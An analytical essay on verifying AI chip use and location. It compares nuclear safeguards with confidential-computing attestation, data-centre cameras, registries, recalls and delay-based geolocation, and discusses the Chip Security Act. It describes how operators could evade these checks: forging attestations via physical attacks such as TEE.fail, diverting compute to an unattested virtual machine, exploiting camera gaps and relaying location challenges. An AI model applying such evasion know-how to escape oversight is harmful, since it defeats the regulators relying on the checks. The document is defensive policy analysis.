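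In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that this result depends on the assumptions. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, protection rises well above the peak in Sagan's model and never collapses. If the multiplier is 0.95, protection approaches 100%. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. Bunn recommended using data from mock attacks on real guard forces, because theory could not show which curve was right.

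His reply is persuasive about guards, and the same approach makes sense for seals and cameras, because only a test of the whole system is likely to show whether two supposedly independent devices are in fact independent. Johnston himself accepts layering when a careful analysis supports it or when every available measure is poor. But a cheap fix for a known flaw is worth making in either case.

### How Iraq's programme escaped the inspectors

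Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found no diversion. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the earlier inspectors had visited, but in buildings they did not inspect. More seals or better cameras on the declared material would not have exposed the programme.

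The IAEA's agreements already covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. But inspectors had mostly checked whether declarations were correct, and had done much less to check whether they were complete. In 1993, the agency began a programme to change this, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept such a protocol report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mining, and give inspectors access to more places. The usual notice is at least 24 hours, but it can be as short as two hours for another building on a site where inspectors are already working.

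Inspectors also began wiping surfaces with clean cloths to collect traces of nuclear material. Laboratories can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and the results can reveal past work that a state did not declare.

The IAEA now plans safeguards for each state as a whole. Its analysts list the technically plausible paths by which the state could acquire enough material for one weapon, without judging whether the government intends to follow them. For example, a state might take declared spent fuel, secretly extract plutonium from it at a declared plant, and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The agency then chooses measures to detect steps along each path. It relies mostly on the state's reports and its own inspections, but also uses public sources and information from third parties, which can include other governments' intelligence.

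Some governments asked the IAEA to clarify how far this approach would go. The agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explained that the approach gave neither states nor the IAEA any new rights or obligations. The change was slow, and NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020) still listed it as incomplete almost three decades after the discoveries in Iraq.

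Looking at the whole state addresses the gap that Iraq exploited, but it also makes one layer of safeguards depend on another. If the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it can reduce some checks at declared sites. This is a sensible way to save effort, since spent fuel is of little use for weapons without a plant to extract the plutonium. But if the agency has missed a hidden plant, it may also be watching the fuel less closely.

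### Electronics that both sides have to trust

Verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads is harder because inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead but its owner cannot show them measurements that reveal the design. A common proposal is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the secret measurement inside a closed system and displays only an unclassified result, such as a green or red light. American and Russian specialists were working on such technology by the early 2000s.

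If the owner builds the instrument, inspectors may suspect a hidden function that turns the light green for a fake warhead. If the inspectors build it, the owner may suspect that it secretly stores or transmits the measurements. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, thought engineers could make an information barrier that worked reliably and kept secrets, but doubted that inspectors could ever have good reason to trust a device that the inspected state built and operated. They said this problem "may not be solvable".

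Testing cannot rule out a hidden function that stays dormant until it receives a secret signal. A 128-bit signal has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years. Studying the blueprints cannot rule out a hidden function either, because the finished chip may differ from them. Inspectors could pick one of several supposedly identical devices at random and take it apart. An owner who altered every device would then risk being caught, but the inspectors might overlook a tiny change in a complex chip, and the owner could tamper with the remaining devices later. The owner will also be reluctant to hand over the device that took the measurement, since it may still contain secrets.

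Johnston and Warner also compared security measures against 25 warning signs of "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little against a determined adversary. They judged that 17 of the signs applied to information barriers and six to the rule that two people must be present for sensitive nuclear tasks. These scores are subjective, and some of the signs, such as the task being very difficult, would apply to any ambitious project. The scores support caution about information barriers but do not prove that a trustworthy one is impossible.

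Ordinary safeguards mostly avoid this deadlock because the IAEA can use its own seals and cameras, and can take some simple seals back to headquarters for examination. AI chips are closer to the warhead case because they are extremely complex and process information that their owners want to keep secret. Some AI proposals therefore try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

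Handling nuclear material leaves particles behind, so inspectors can sometimes use swipe samples to find evidence of work that ended before they arrived. A data centre uses power and gives off heat while it trains a model, but training leaves no comparable physical trace on the chips or the building. The remaining evidence is mostly digital, and the owner can delete or alter it. AI verifiers therefore have to secure reliable records while the work is happening.

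Seals are also better suited to plutonium in storage, which can sit untouched for months, than to working chips, which need maintenance and replacement. If one company had 100,000 chips, sealing each one would take more than three times as many seals as IAEA inspectors verified worldwide in 2021 (about 27,900). Sealing whole racks or rooms would take far fewer, but each repair would then break a seal that protects many chips.

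Chips are also easier than nuclear material to move undetected. Radiation detectors at a doorway can pick up passing plutonium, but a chip that is switched off gives off no such signal. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that buyers can resell exported chips, transfer them or build them into larger clusters. Many chips pass through a network of small resellers in several countries, so a verifier may lose track of them before they reach a building where an inspector could seal them.

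## Confidential computing: attestation that depends on a guarded building

Companies already sell the kind of attestation that AI verification would need. Cloud customers use confidential computing to confirm that a rented machine runs their own program and that the cloud company's staff cannot read their data. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it works on three generations of the company's AI chips and, on the newest, can cover a whole rack. But attestations are signed with keys and can be trusted only if those keys stay secret, and chip makers rely partly on the building's security to protect them.

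### From a key in the chip to a verdict

Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a server with an Nvidia H100, a GPU commonly used for AI, is running an approved program. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's main processor encrypts. The regulator needs two attestations. One comes from the main processor, made by Intel or AMD, and covers the virtual machine and its software. The other covers the GPU and its firmware. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the GPU's attestation works.

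Attestation starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. The regulator has to trust that Nvidia destroyed them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, can in principle sign valid reports about any software without having the chip.

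When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It also measures the firmware by computing a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. The main processor does the same for the virtual machine. At this step, the regulator trusts that the chip makers wrote firmware without backdoors or serious bugs, which outsiders would find hard to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component of Nvidia's system, a driver module, was open source.

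The regulator also has to trust whoever decided what to measure. If a setting affects what the program does but is not measured, the operator can change it without changing the fingerprint. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized this kind of weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service.

The regulator then sends a random number, which stops the operator from replaying an old report. The GPU adds the number to its measurements and signs the result with an attestation key, which it generates at each full reset and certifies with its permanent key. The regulator can rely on the signature only if nobody has copied either key out of the hardware, so it is trusting everyone who has been alone with the server, including the operator.

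To check the signature, the regulator follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them. This requires trusting Nvidia to certify only genuine chips and to quickly revoke the certificates of compromised ones.

Finally, somebody has to compare the measurements with known good values. Nvidia runs an online service that makes the comparison and returns a signed verdict, and the regulator then applies its own policy to that verdict. The regulator can also make the comparison itself, but its list of revoked certificates may be out of date, and the known good values still come from Nvidia.

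For GPUs, one company, Nvidia, makes the key, writes the firmware, issues the certificates and normally runs the check. A compromise of Nvidia could therefore defeat all of these layers, even though they look separate. A cloud customer can probably tolerate that risk, but it is a bigger problem for a treaty. Gloria Z thinks states are unlikely to accept relying only on chip makers headquartered in one country.

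Even if every step works, the regulator gets only a fingerprint of the program and still needs to know which source code produced that program. Ideally, anyone could compile the published code and get an identical program. Gloria Z says this is not yet normal practice, and it is especially difficult for AI companies that keep their code secret.

### Physical attacks and the chip makers' exclusions

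Chip makers design confidential computing mainly to stop attacks through software. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from Nvidia's threat model but promises protection against "basic" ones, such as tapping the connections between components. Some of the design relies on the building to keep attackers out. In servers with eight Hopper GPUs, for example, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted, although the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

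In autumn 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek, but TEE.fail worked on the latest confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD. Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on those virtual machines, so TEE.fail undermined it too.

The attacks let someone with physical access to a server sign false attestations. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses the technology. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test version of a blockchain network that was supposed to admit only genuine protected machines. The TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed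 at Intel's highest trust level.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a verifier would not notice a forged report that passes every check.

Neither processor maker changed its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". The Ritual engineer argues that no update can remove the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware.

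Vendors sometimes address attacks that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different attack that also required physical access and fell outside the threat model. Intel (2025) points to a feature of its newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But its main advice to anyone who relies on attestation is to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", so they still depend on the building's security where the hardware's protection falls short.

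Policymakers could easily miss that attestation depends on the building being guarded. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", a claim the chip makers' own documents contradict.

Guards and cameras don't help against attacks through software. In 2026, researchers presented Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD servers without physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that it worked every time. Chip makers do accept responsibility for this kind of attack. AMD describes another in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* and has released fixes for it. The verifier is responsible for rejecting reports from machines without the latest fixes, but it cannot do this for undisclosed flaws.

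### When the operator is the party under inspection

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for most paying customers. A hospital that rents a machine from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers, other customers and a dishonest system administrator. An outsider would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks to reach the server. The cloud company itself could attack the machine, but it would gain little from one hospital's records and might lose its business if an employee talked.

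Deterrence requires that the probability of detection times the penalty exceed the gain from cheating. That condition is easy to meet in this case, but much harder to meet when an AI developer runs its own data centre and a regulator wants to know whether it is training a forbidden model. The developer may gain a great deal from cheating. It also employs the guards and doesn't need to break in, so it is best placed to carry out the physical attack that chip makers exclude from their threat models.

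Many AI developers rent chips in another company's data centre. That company controls the servers and may have little reason to help the developer cheat, but it is not fully independent, since the developer may be one of its largest customers.

Between states, even this separation may disappear. The Ritual engineer notes that a government can compel a cloud company under its jurisdiction to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. If the United States were the prover in an agreement with China, China would have little reason to trust an American cloud company's statement that nobody had touched its servers.

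### Tying a report to a known data centre

An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. A developer could forge reports with a key from a server in a warehouse, and cameras in the declared data centre would record nothing unusual. The verifier needs a way to tie each report to a machine in a building it knows about.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, do this with a second security chip, which sits on the server's motherboard and has a certificate from the cloud company. Both this chip and the main processor record how the server's software started. If an attacker combines reports from two different machines, the records should not match. The researchers built a working version on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved mathematically that it resists such substitutions, even if an attacker controls all the software on the host.

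The proof assumes that the cloud company does not tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues defend this on economic grounds, arguing that the damage to the company's reputation would outweigh any gain from an attack. That is a sensible assumption for their intended users, but if a developer owns its servers, a verifier would need to establish that the developer has not tampered with them.

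Google now offers a simpler check. Each Intel attestation contains an identifier for the physical host, according to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. Anyone can look up the identifier in a public registry to find the host's location and the date when Google last issued its attestation certificates. The software company Flashbots has added this lookup to its verification tools so that users can tell a Google data centre from "potentially someone's basement".

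Flashbots would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt. Intel has proposed one in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual engineer says that the tools have not shipped and that AMD has not announced an equivalent.

With both the registry and Intel's method, the operator vouches for itself. A separate initiative, also called Proof of Cloud, uses outside witnesses. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance behind it, says that several members must sign each entry in a registry of machines, and that they check the machines through audits and site visits. It adds that an attacker would have to compromise both the hardware and the physical location, which is true of an outsider but not of an operator, who already controls the location.

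*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes three planned levels for the initiative. At the first, which is the only one in operation, people confirm that a provider has a particular machine. The second would add the cryptographic method from Rezabek and colleagues, and the third would monitor machines continuously. The first level seems hard to scale because somebody has to check every processor. Checking a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would mean visiting 12,500 servers, and inspectors would not know what happened to a server after they left.

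### Cameras, access logs and attestation in one record

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Aarne, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observes that attestation currently covers a patchwork of individual devices. He proposes extending it to a whole data centre. His main addition is continuous physical monitoring, using tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access, along with access controls whose records outsiders can verify.

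Combining attestation records with door logs and camera footage could reveal things that each would miss alone. Suppose a server goes offline at 3 a.m. and comes back 20 minutes later with a valid attestation. That could be an ordinary restart, but if the door log shows that someone entered the room at 2:55 and the camera shows the server open, the verifier has good reason to investigate. It would also be suspicious if the camera was off during that time.

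Aarne expects the system to have commercial uses, such as letting AI companies continuously show regulators that they are meeting security requirements. Under an international agreement, a state might use it to show that a model has certain safeguards, or that humans can read its reasoning, without revealing the model. But he says that engineers still have to develop much of the technology, and that governments need precise standards before they can require it or write it into an agreement.

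He does not say who would own the cameras, hold their keys or store the footage, and the value of the arrangement depends on these details.

### One operator in charge of both layers

Physical monitoring fills the gap that attestation leaves against the attacks of autumn 2025. The attestation passes whether or not someone has stolen the key, so protection against these attacks depends entirely on the guards, cameras and logs. If the operator also runs those, it can defeat both the attestation and the monitoring without outside help.

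The table shows which protection has to catch each attack and who would normally control it.

| Attack | What has to catch it | Who normally controls that protection |
|---|---|---|
| Forging reports with a key from a server elsewhere | A list of the chips in the declared building | The operator, or outside witnesses |
| Taking a key from a server in the declared building | Cameras, access logs and guards | The operator |
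| Taking a key before the cameras are running | Custody records, or new keys issued under supervision | Chip maker and operator |
| Exploiting a software flaw | Updates, and a verifier that rejects old versions | Chip maker and verifier |

The operator can still interrupt tamper-evident cameras, because it supplies their power and network connection and can schedule maintenance. The Ritual engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. A camera that works 99.9% of the time is off for almost nine hours a year, enough for 35 attacks of that length. The operator may need only one, since a stolen key stays useful until someone revokes it.

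Inspections cannot fully make up for a gap in the footage. When a camera fails in a plutonium store, inspectors can measure the material again, but copying a key leaves the original in place, so a server may look the same afterwards. Inspectors who open a random sample of servers might find equipment left attached, but not equipment that someone had already removed.

A safer rule would be to treat every unexplained gap as a possible theft and replace the keys. Intel's proposed ownership statements would help, because resetting a processor gives it a new identity and invalidates earlier statements about it. But the operator signs the new statement, so for verification an inspector would have to supervise the reset and sign as well. Frequent power cuts would make this burdensome for an honest operator, and the parties would need to agree in advance how long a gap can last before it triggers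 a reset.

The most direct way to make the layers independent is for the verifier to install its own cameras and send the footage off site as it is recorded, much as nuclear inspectors use their own equipment. An operator could reasonably object because footage from inside a data centre could reveal its hardware and layout. Pointing the cameras only at doors and server cabinets would reduce that risk. Purpose-built sealed enclosures could reduce the area that cameras need to watch, though someone would still have to inspect the seals.

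Monitoring also has to begin early enough. If the developer had the servers to itself for a month before the cameras went up, even perfect footage from then on cannot show what happened during that month. The verifier would have to follow the servers from the factory or issue new keys once monitoring had started.

### Monitoring AI with trusted execution environments

Gloria Z is more optimistic than this list of problems might suggest, in an assessment she wrote during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that is not an official MIRI position. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already designed AI services around confidential computing to convince users that nobody can read their messages. An auditor could use the same attestations to confirm that a service applies certain safety filters and keeps certain logs, without reading any messages. Commercial demand would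 then pay for much of the development.

Gloria Z also identifies a large gap that would remain even if nobody could steal a key. An attestation covers one virtual machine, but the operator can run something else in a second one on the same hardware. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator diverts 1% of that capacity. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the diverted share would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, a strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

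Catching this requires other evidence about how the chips are used. Gloria Z suggests measuring power use and network traffic, repeating randomly chosen computations, and giving chips surprise tasks that they can complete quickly only if the declared model is in their memory. Several of these measurements come from equipment in the operator's building, so it matters who controls that equipment, as it does with the cameras. Gloria Z considers both accounting for all the computation and the reliance on chip makers to create and certify keys to be unsolved problems.

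Gloria Z thinks the many known security flaws can be fixed through years of testing and a move towards chip designs that outsiders can inspect. That seems plausible for software flaws. Physical attacks are harder to address because, as Gloria Z acknowledges, companies gain little from protecting a commercial service against extreme adversaries. The responses from Intel and AMD are consistent with this. Governments that want protection against operators will probably have to pay for it or require it.

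The pilot evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, addressed the easier problem of testing a model while the developer and the evaluator keep their secrets from each other. The partners took part voluntarily, so the pilot did not test whether the hardware would withstand a developer determined to cheat. Such an evaluation also cannot show that the model tested is the one the developer later releases to the public, or that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere. A more demanding trial would give a red team control of the servers and the building, and have it try to pass off a weaker model as the one the evaluator had asked to test.

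## Chip location checks: signal delay backed by registries, recalls and law

An ordinary attestation shows which chip signed a report, but not where the chip was. Location is the main question for export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a chip that a company in Malaysia bought lawfully could be in a Chinese data centre a month later. Delay-based location verification uses the chip's signing key and a timer to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

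### From a reply time to a maximum distance

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place. It sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server stops the timer when the reply arrives. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the limit is:

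maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Hainan.

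The reply shows only that the chip is within 400 km of the server, so it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. The true distance may be much less, because cables take detours, routers add delays and the chip needs time to sign. Replies to several servers each give a circle on the map, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

A chip that replies after 30 milliseconds could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes parts of southern China, or it could be across the street on a congested network. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to investigate further, although a fast one can rule out prohibited locations.

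A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. However, Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fibre lines and fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet speeds. For example, a verifier might assume 50 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time, based on ordinary traffic in the region. A chip in Hainan with a direct private line could reply in 20 milliseconds, and the verifier would wrongly place it within 1,000 km of Singapore.

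The safest calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio links and some newer fibres come close to it. But this makes the circle larger. A reply after 4 milliseconds gives a limit of 600 km instead of 400 km.

Larger circles are a particular problem near borders. If a server is 150 km from a country where the chips are forbidden, only a reply within 1 millisecond rules that country out. Many legally located chips would fail this test unless very close to the server. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of smuggling.

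### Silent chips and misleading replies

The timing calculation assumes that the chip is switched on, that nobody has copied its key and that the server is honest. The table lists what could help when one of these assumptions is false, or when replies are too slow to be useful.

| Gap | Complementary mechanism | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is in transit, in storage or switched off | A registry, plus random recalls | The chip was never in the registry |
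| Somebody relays or slows the replies | A dense network of servers | There is no server near the site |
| A device with a copied key replies from the approved address | Recalls, or inspections by video or in person | The inspector accepts a replica |
| An attacker controls a server | Several servers and an independent operator | The attacker also controls the operator |

A smuggler could use a device at an approved site in Singapore to relay each challenge to a chip in Hainan and send back the chip's reply, but the trip would add about 20 milliseconds. The relay works only if the verifier accepts slow replies, as it might have to where servers are sparse.

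Compromised servers are more dangerous because whoever controls one can report any reply time. More precise timing would not help against compromised servers or copied keys.

The gap that takes the least skill to exploit is the period before a chip goes online. Chips in a shipping crate cannot reply to a landmark server, so the check would not detect a theft on the way to the data centre. The missing chips would never reply, but chips legitimately stored in a warehouse don't reply either. To tell the two apart, a verifier needs to know where each chip should be and when it should have gone online.

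### Registries, recalls and cameras

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, does not have that information for most chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its licence applications and export filings show who received how many chips over time, but not which chips are in a building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although data centres in one approved-customer programme must keep them and report twice a year.

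A proposed central registry would record chips' serial numbers and owners. Chips would also have to be registered at specific locations, which would make false locations easier to spot. Ideally, the registry would cover resales in other countries, but that would need help from resellers and foreign governments, who may not provide it.

The other methods all work better with a registry, and recalls cannot work without one, so a failure in the registry could weaken them all at once. If a corrupt employee deletes 500 entries, nobody will ask where those chips are, no matter how good the servers and cameras are. Registering each chip at the factory and keeping a copy of the records with a separate organisation would reduce this risk.

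#### Random recalls

Under a recall scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check each chip and return it. An owner who failed to deliver a chip would face an investigation or a site visit. The check would work even for chips that are switched off, and a copied key would not be enough to pass it.

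Avellar and Grunewald think recalls would place only a small burden on owners because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. They expect recalls to add only a small fraction to this number.

Whether so few recalls would be enough depends on how many chips the owner has diverted. If all 2,000 have gone to China, a single recall should reveal the diversion. If only 10% have, three recalls a year have about a 27% chance of selecting a missing chip. Raising that to 96% would take 30 recalls, more than three times the number of ordinary replacements. Recalls can therefore detect the loss of a whole shipment with little effort, but detecting owners who divert a few chips at a time is more burdensome.

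The deadline also leaves some room for cheating. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler might get one chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place. Recalling dozens of chips at once would also make cheating harder.

Staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. To limit the cost, the scheme could start in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald regard printed serial numbers as a first screen in site inspections, and a signed reply from a working chip as stronger confirmation. It would make sense to test recalled chips the same way.

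#### Remote video inspections

Video inspection is cheaper than a site visit. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera through the building. The main danger is that the operator could replace the live video with an AI-generated one.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the auditor control the encrypted video connection, and that each fixed camera have a cryptographic identity and be in view of another camera. They also recommend that the auditor make unexpected requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code or open a particular server. For stronger protection, laser scanners could monitor movement around the equipment, as they do in some nuclear facilities, so that an operator would have to fool several kinds of sensor at once.

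Even genuine video mainly shows racks and labels, which may not match the chips inside. Auditors could connect a machine on camera to entries in the registry by asking an employee to switch it off and confirming that its chips stop replying to the location check. This would not be conclusive if an accomplice could switch off a device with copied keys at the same moment.

### How two studies compare the methods

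Avellar and Grunewald rate ways of checking where exported chips are, all of which they think could be in place within about a year.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Fixed-camera inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only |
| Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
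| Random recalls | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |

"Novel" means that nobody was using the method to verify export controls, so the high ratings for recalls and delay-based checks are predictions. Developers have built a rudimentary delay-based system for Nvidia's H100 chips, which shows that the basic exchange works but not how often the system would catch a smuggler trying to defeat it.

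Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on figures from an earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If the system covered a million chips, even the higher server cost would be only $12.50 per chip each year. These estimates exclude the cost of the staff who would have to investigate when chips fail to reply.

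To use those people efficiently, Avellar and Grunewald propose running delay-based checks continuously, confirming the results periodically by video inspection, and reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports and unexplained anomalies. This is sensible because the cheap delay checks cover every connected chip, while the more expensive inspections go where they are most needed. However, a smuggler who can copy keys would not trigger the delay checks, so some recalls and visits should be random rather than prompted by suspicious replies.

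CSET also favours delay-based checks backed by physical inspections. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and expects delay-based checks to be cheaper than physical inspections and easier to expand as the number of chips grows.

The two studies differ most on recalls. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective, the same as delay-based checks, while CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust. Part of the difference is probably that delay checks are easier to repeat, since a server can challenge every connected chip each hour, while an embassy can receive only a few. But recalls are clearly the better test for a chip that is switched off, so a lower overall ranking is not a good reason to leave them out.

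CSET is also more cautious about the benefits. It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET's caution seems right, since the checks have little value if nobody follows up the leads.

### Nvidia's software and the dispute over feasibility

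Nvidia already has software that can check chips' locations. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its location feature uses communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, starting with the Blackwell generation of chips.

The software was optional at first. On 1 December 2026, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software would verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony that the company had deployed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop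 smuggling" (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

The chip industry's main trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had been much more negative. In March 2026, the association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed a bill to require location checks, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, however, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

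Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he supports the bill and was describing private conversations. But the H100 prototype and Nvidia's decision to require its own software make it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. The association's other objection is stronger, because measuring reply times for cooperative customers is different from catching smugglers. Nvidia's new requirement will provide little evidence about whether the checks can catch smugglers unless somebody stages violations to test them.

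Nvidia already controls the chips' keys and firmware, and with Fleet Intelligence it also runs the servers, so a compromise of the company could defeat that layer too. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it checks and could lose sales by reporting them. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but the third party would still have to trust Nvidia's keys and firmware.

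### The Chip Security Act

The association opposed the Chip Security Act. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

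The mechanism does not have to be in the chip, despite its name. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman reads this to mean that any one of about four options would be enough, and that the Commerce Department would choose which. Avellar and Grunewald quote narrower wording, calling for "mechanisms that implement location verification".

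Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could bring chips back for the visit. This objection is persuasive, but "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still require them in its rules. Rehman also says that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

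The larger weakness is that a single option may be enough to meet the requirement. Chips could be missing for months before anyone noticed if the department accepted only a yearly audit, and a copied key could hide a missing chip indefinitely if it accepted only delay-based checks. The department could avoid both problems by requiring a combination, if the final law allows it.

Lawmakers have since added the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. Congressional leaders released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider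 defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act as part of the package.

As of 9 December, the defence bill was not yet law. The negotiated provisions may differ from the version the committee approved in March.

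### What the law has to supply

Delay-based checks could give export enforcement frequent evidence about chips after their sale, which it mostly lacks. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is still in the right region, as long as the chip's key and the server are secure. BIS could then shift time from buyers whose chips reply reliably to those whose chips do not.

But the check cannot force a reply. Unless the law sets consequences for failing to reply, a smuggler can defeat the system by unplugging the chips and shipping them away. The law or its regulations therefore need to set a deadline for replies and specify what an owner must do when a chip misses it.

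A rule that treated every silent chip as smuggled would be unworkable. If the system covered a million chips and 1% were offline on a typical day because of repairs, storage or network faults, the rule would produce 10,000 false alarms. An unusual number of silent chips at one site is more informative. A data centre with 2,000 chips would normally have about 20 offline, so 200 silent chips would be a good reason to ask for a video inspection or recall some of them. Owners could report in advance when they expect to take chips offline, but inspectors should check some of these reports because a smuggler could falsely claim that chips are in storage.

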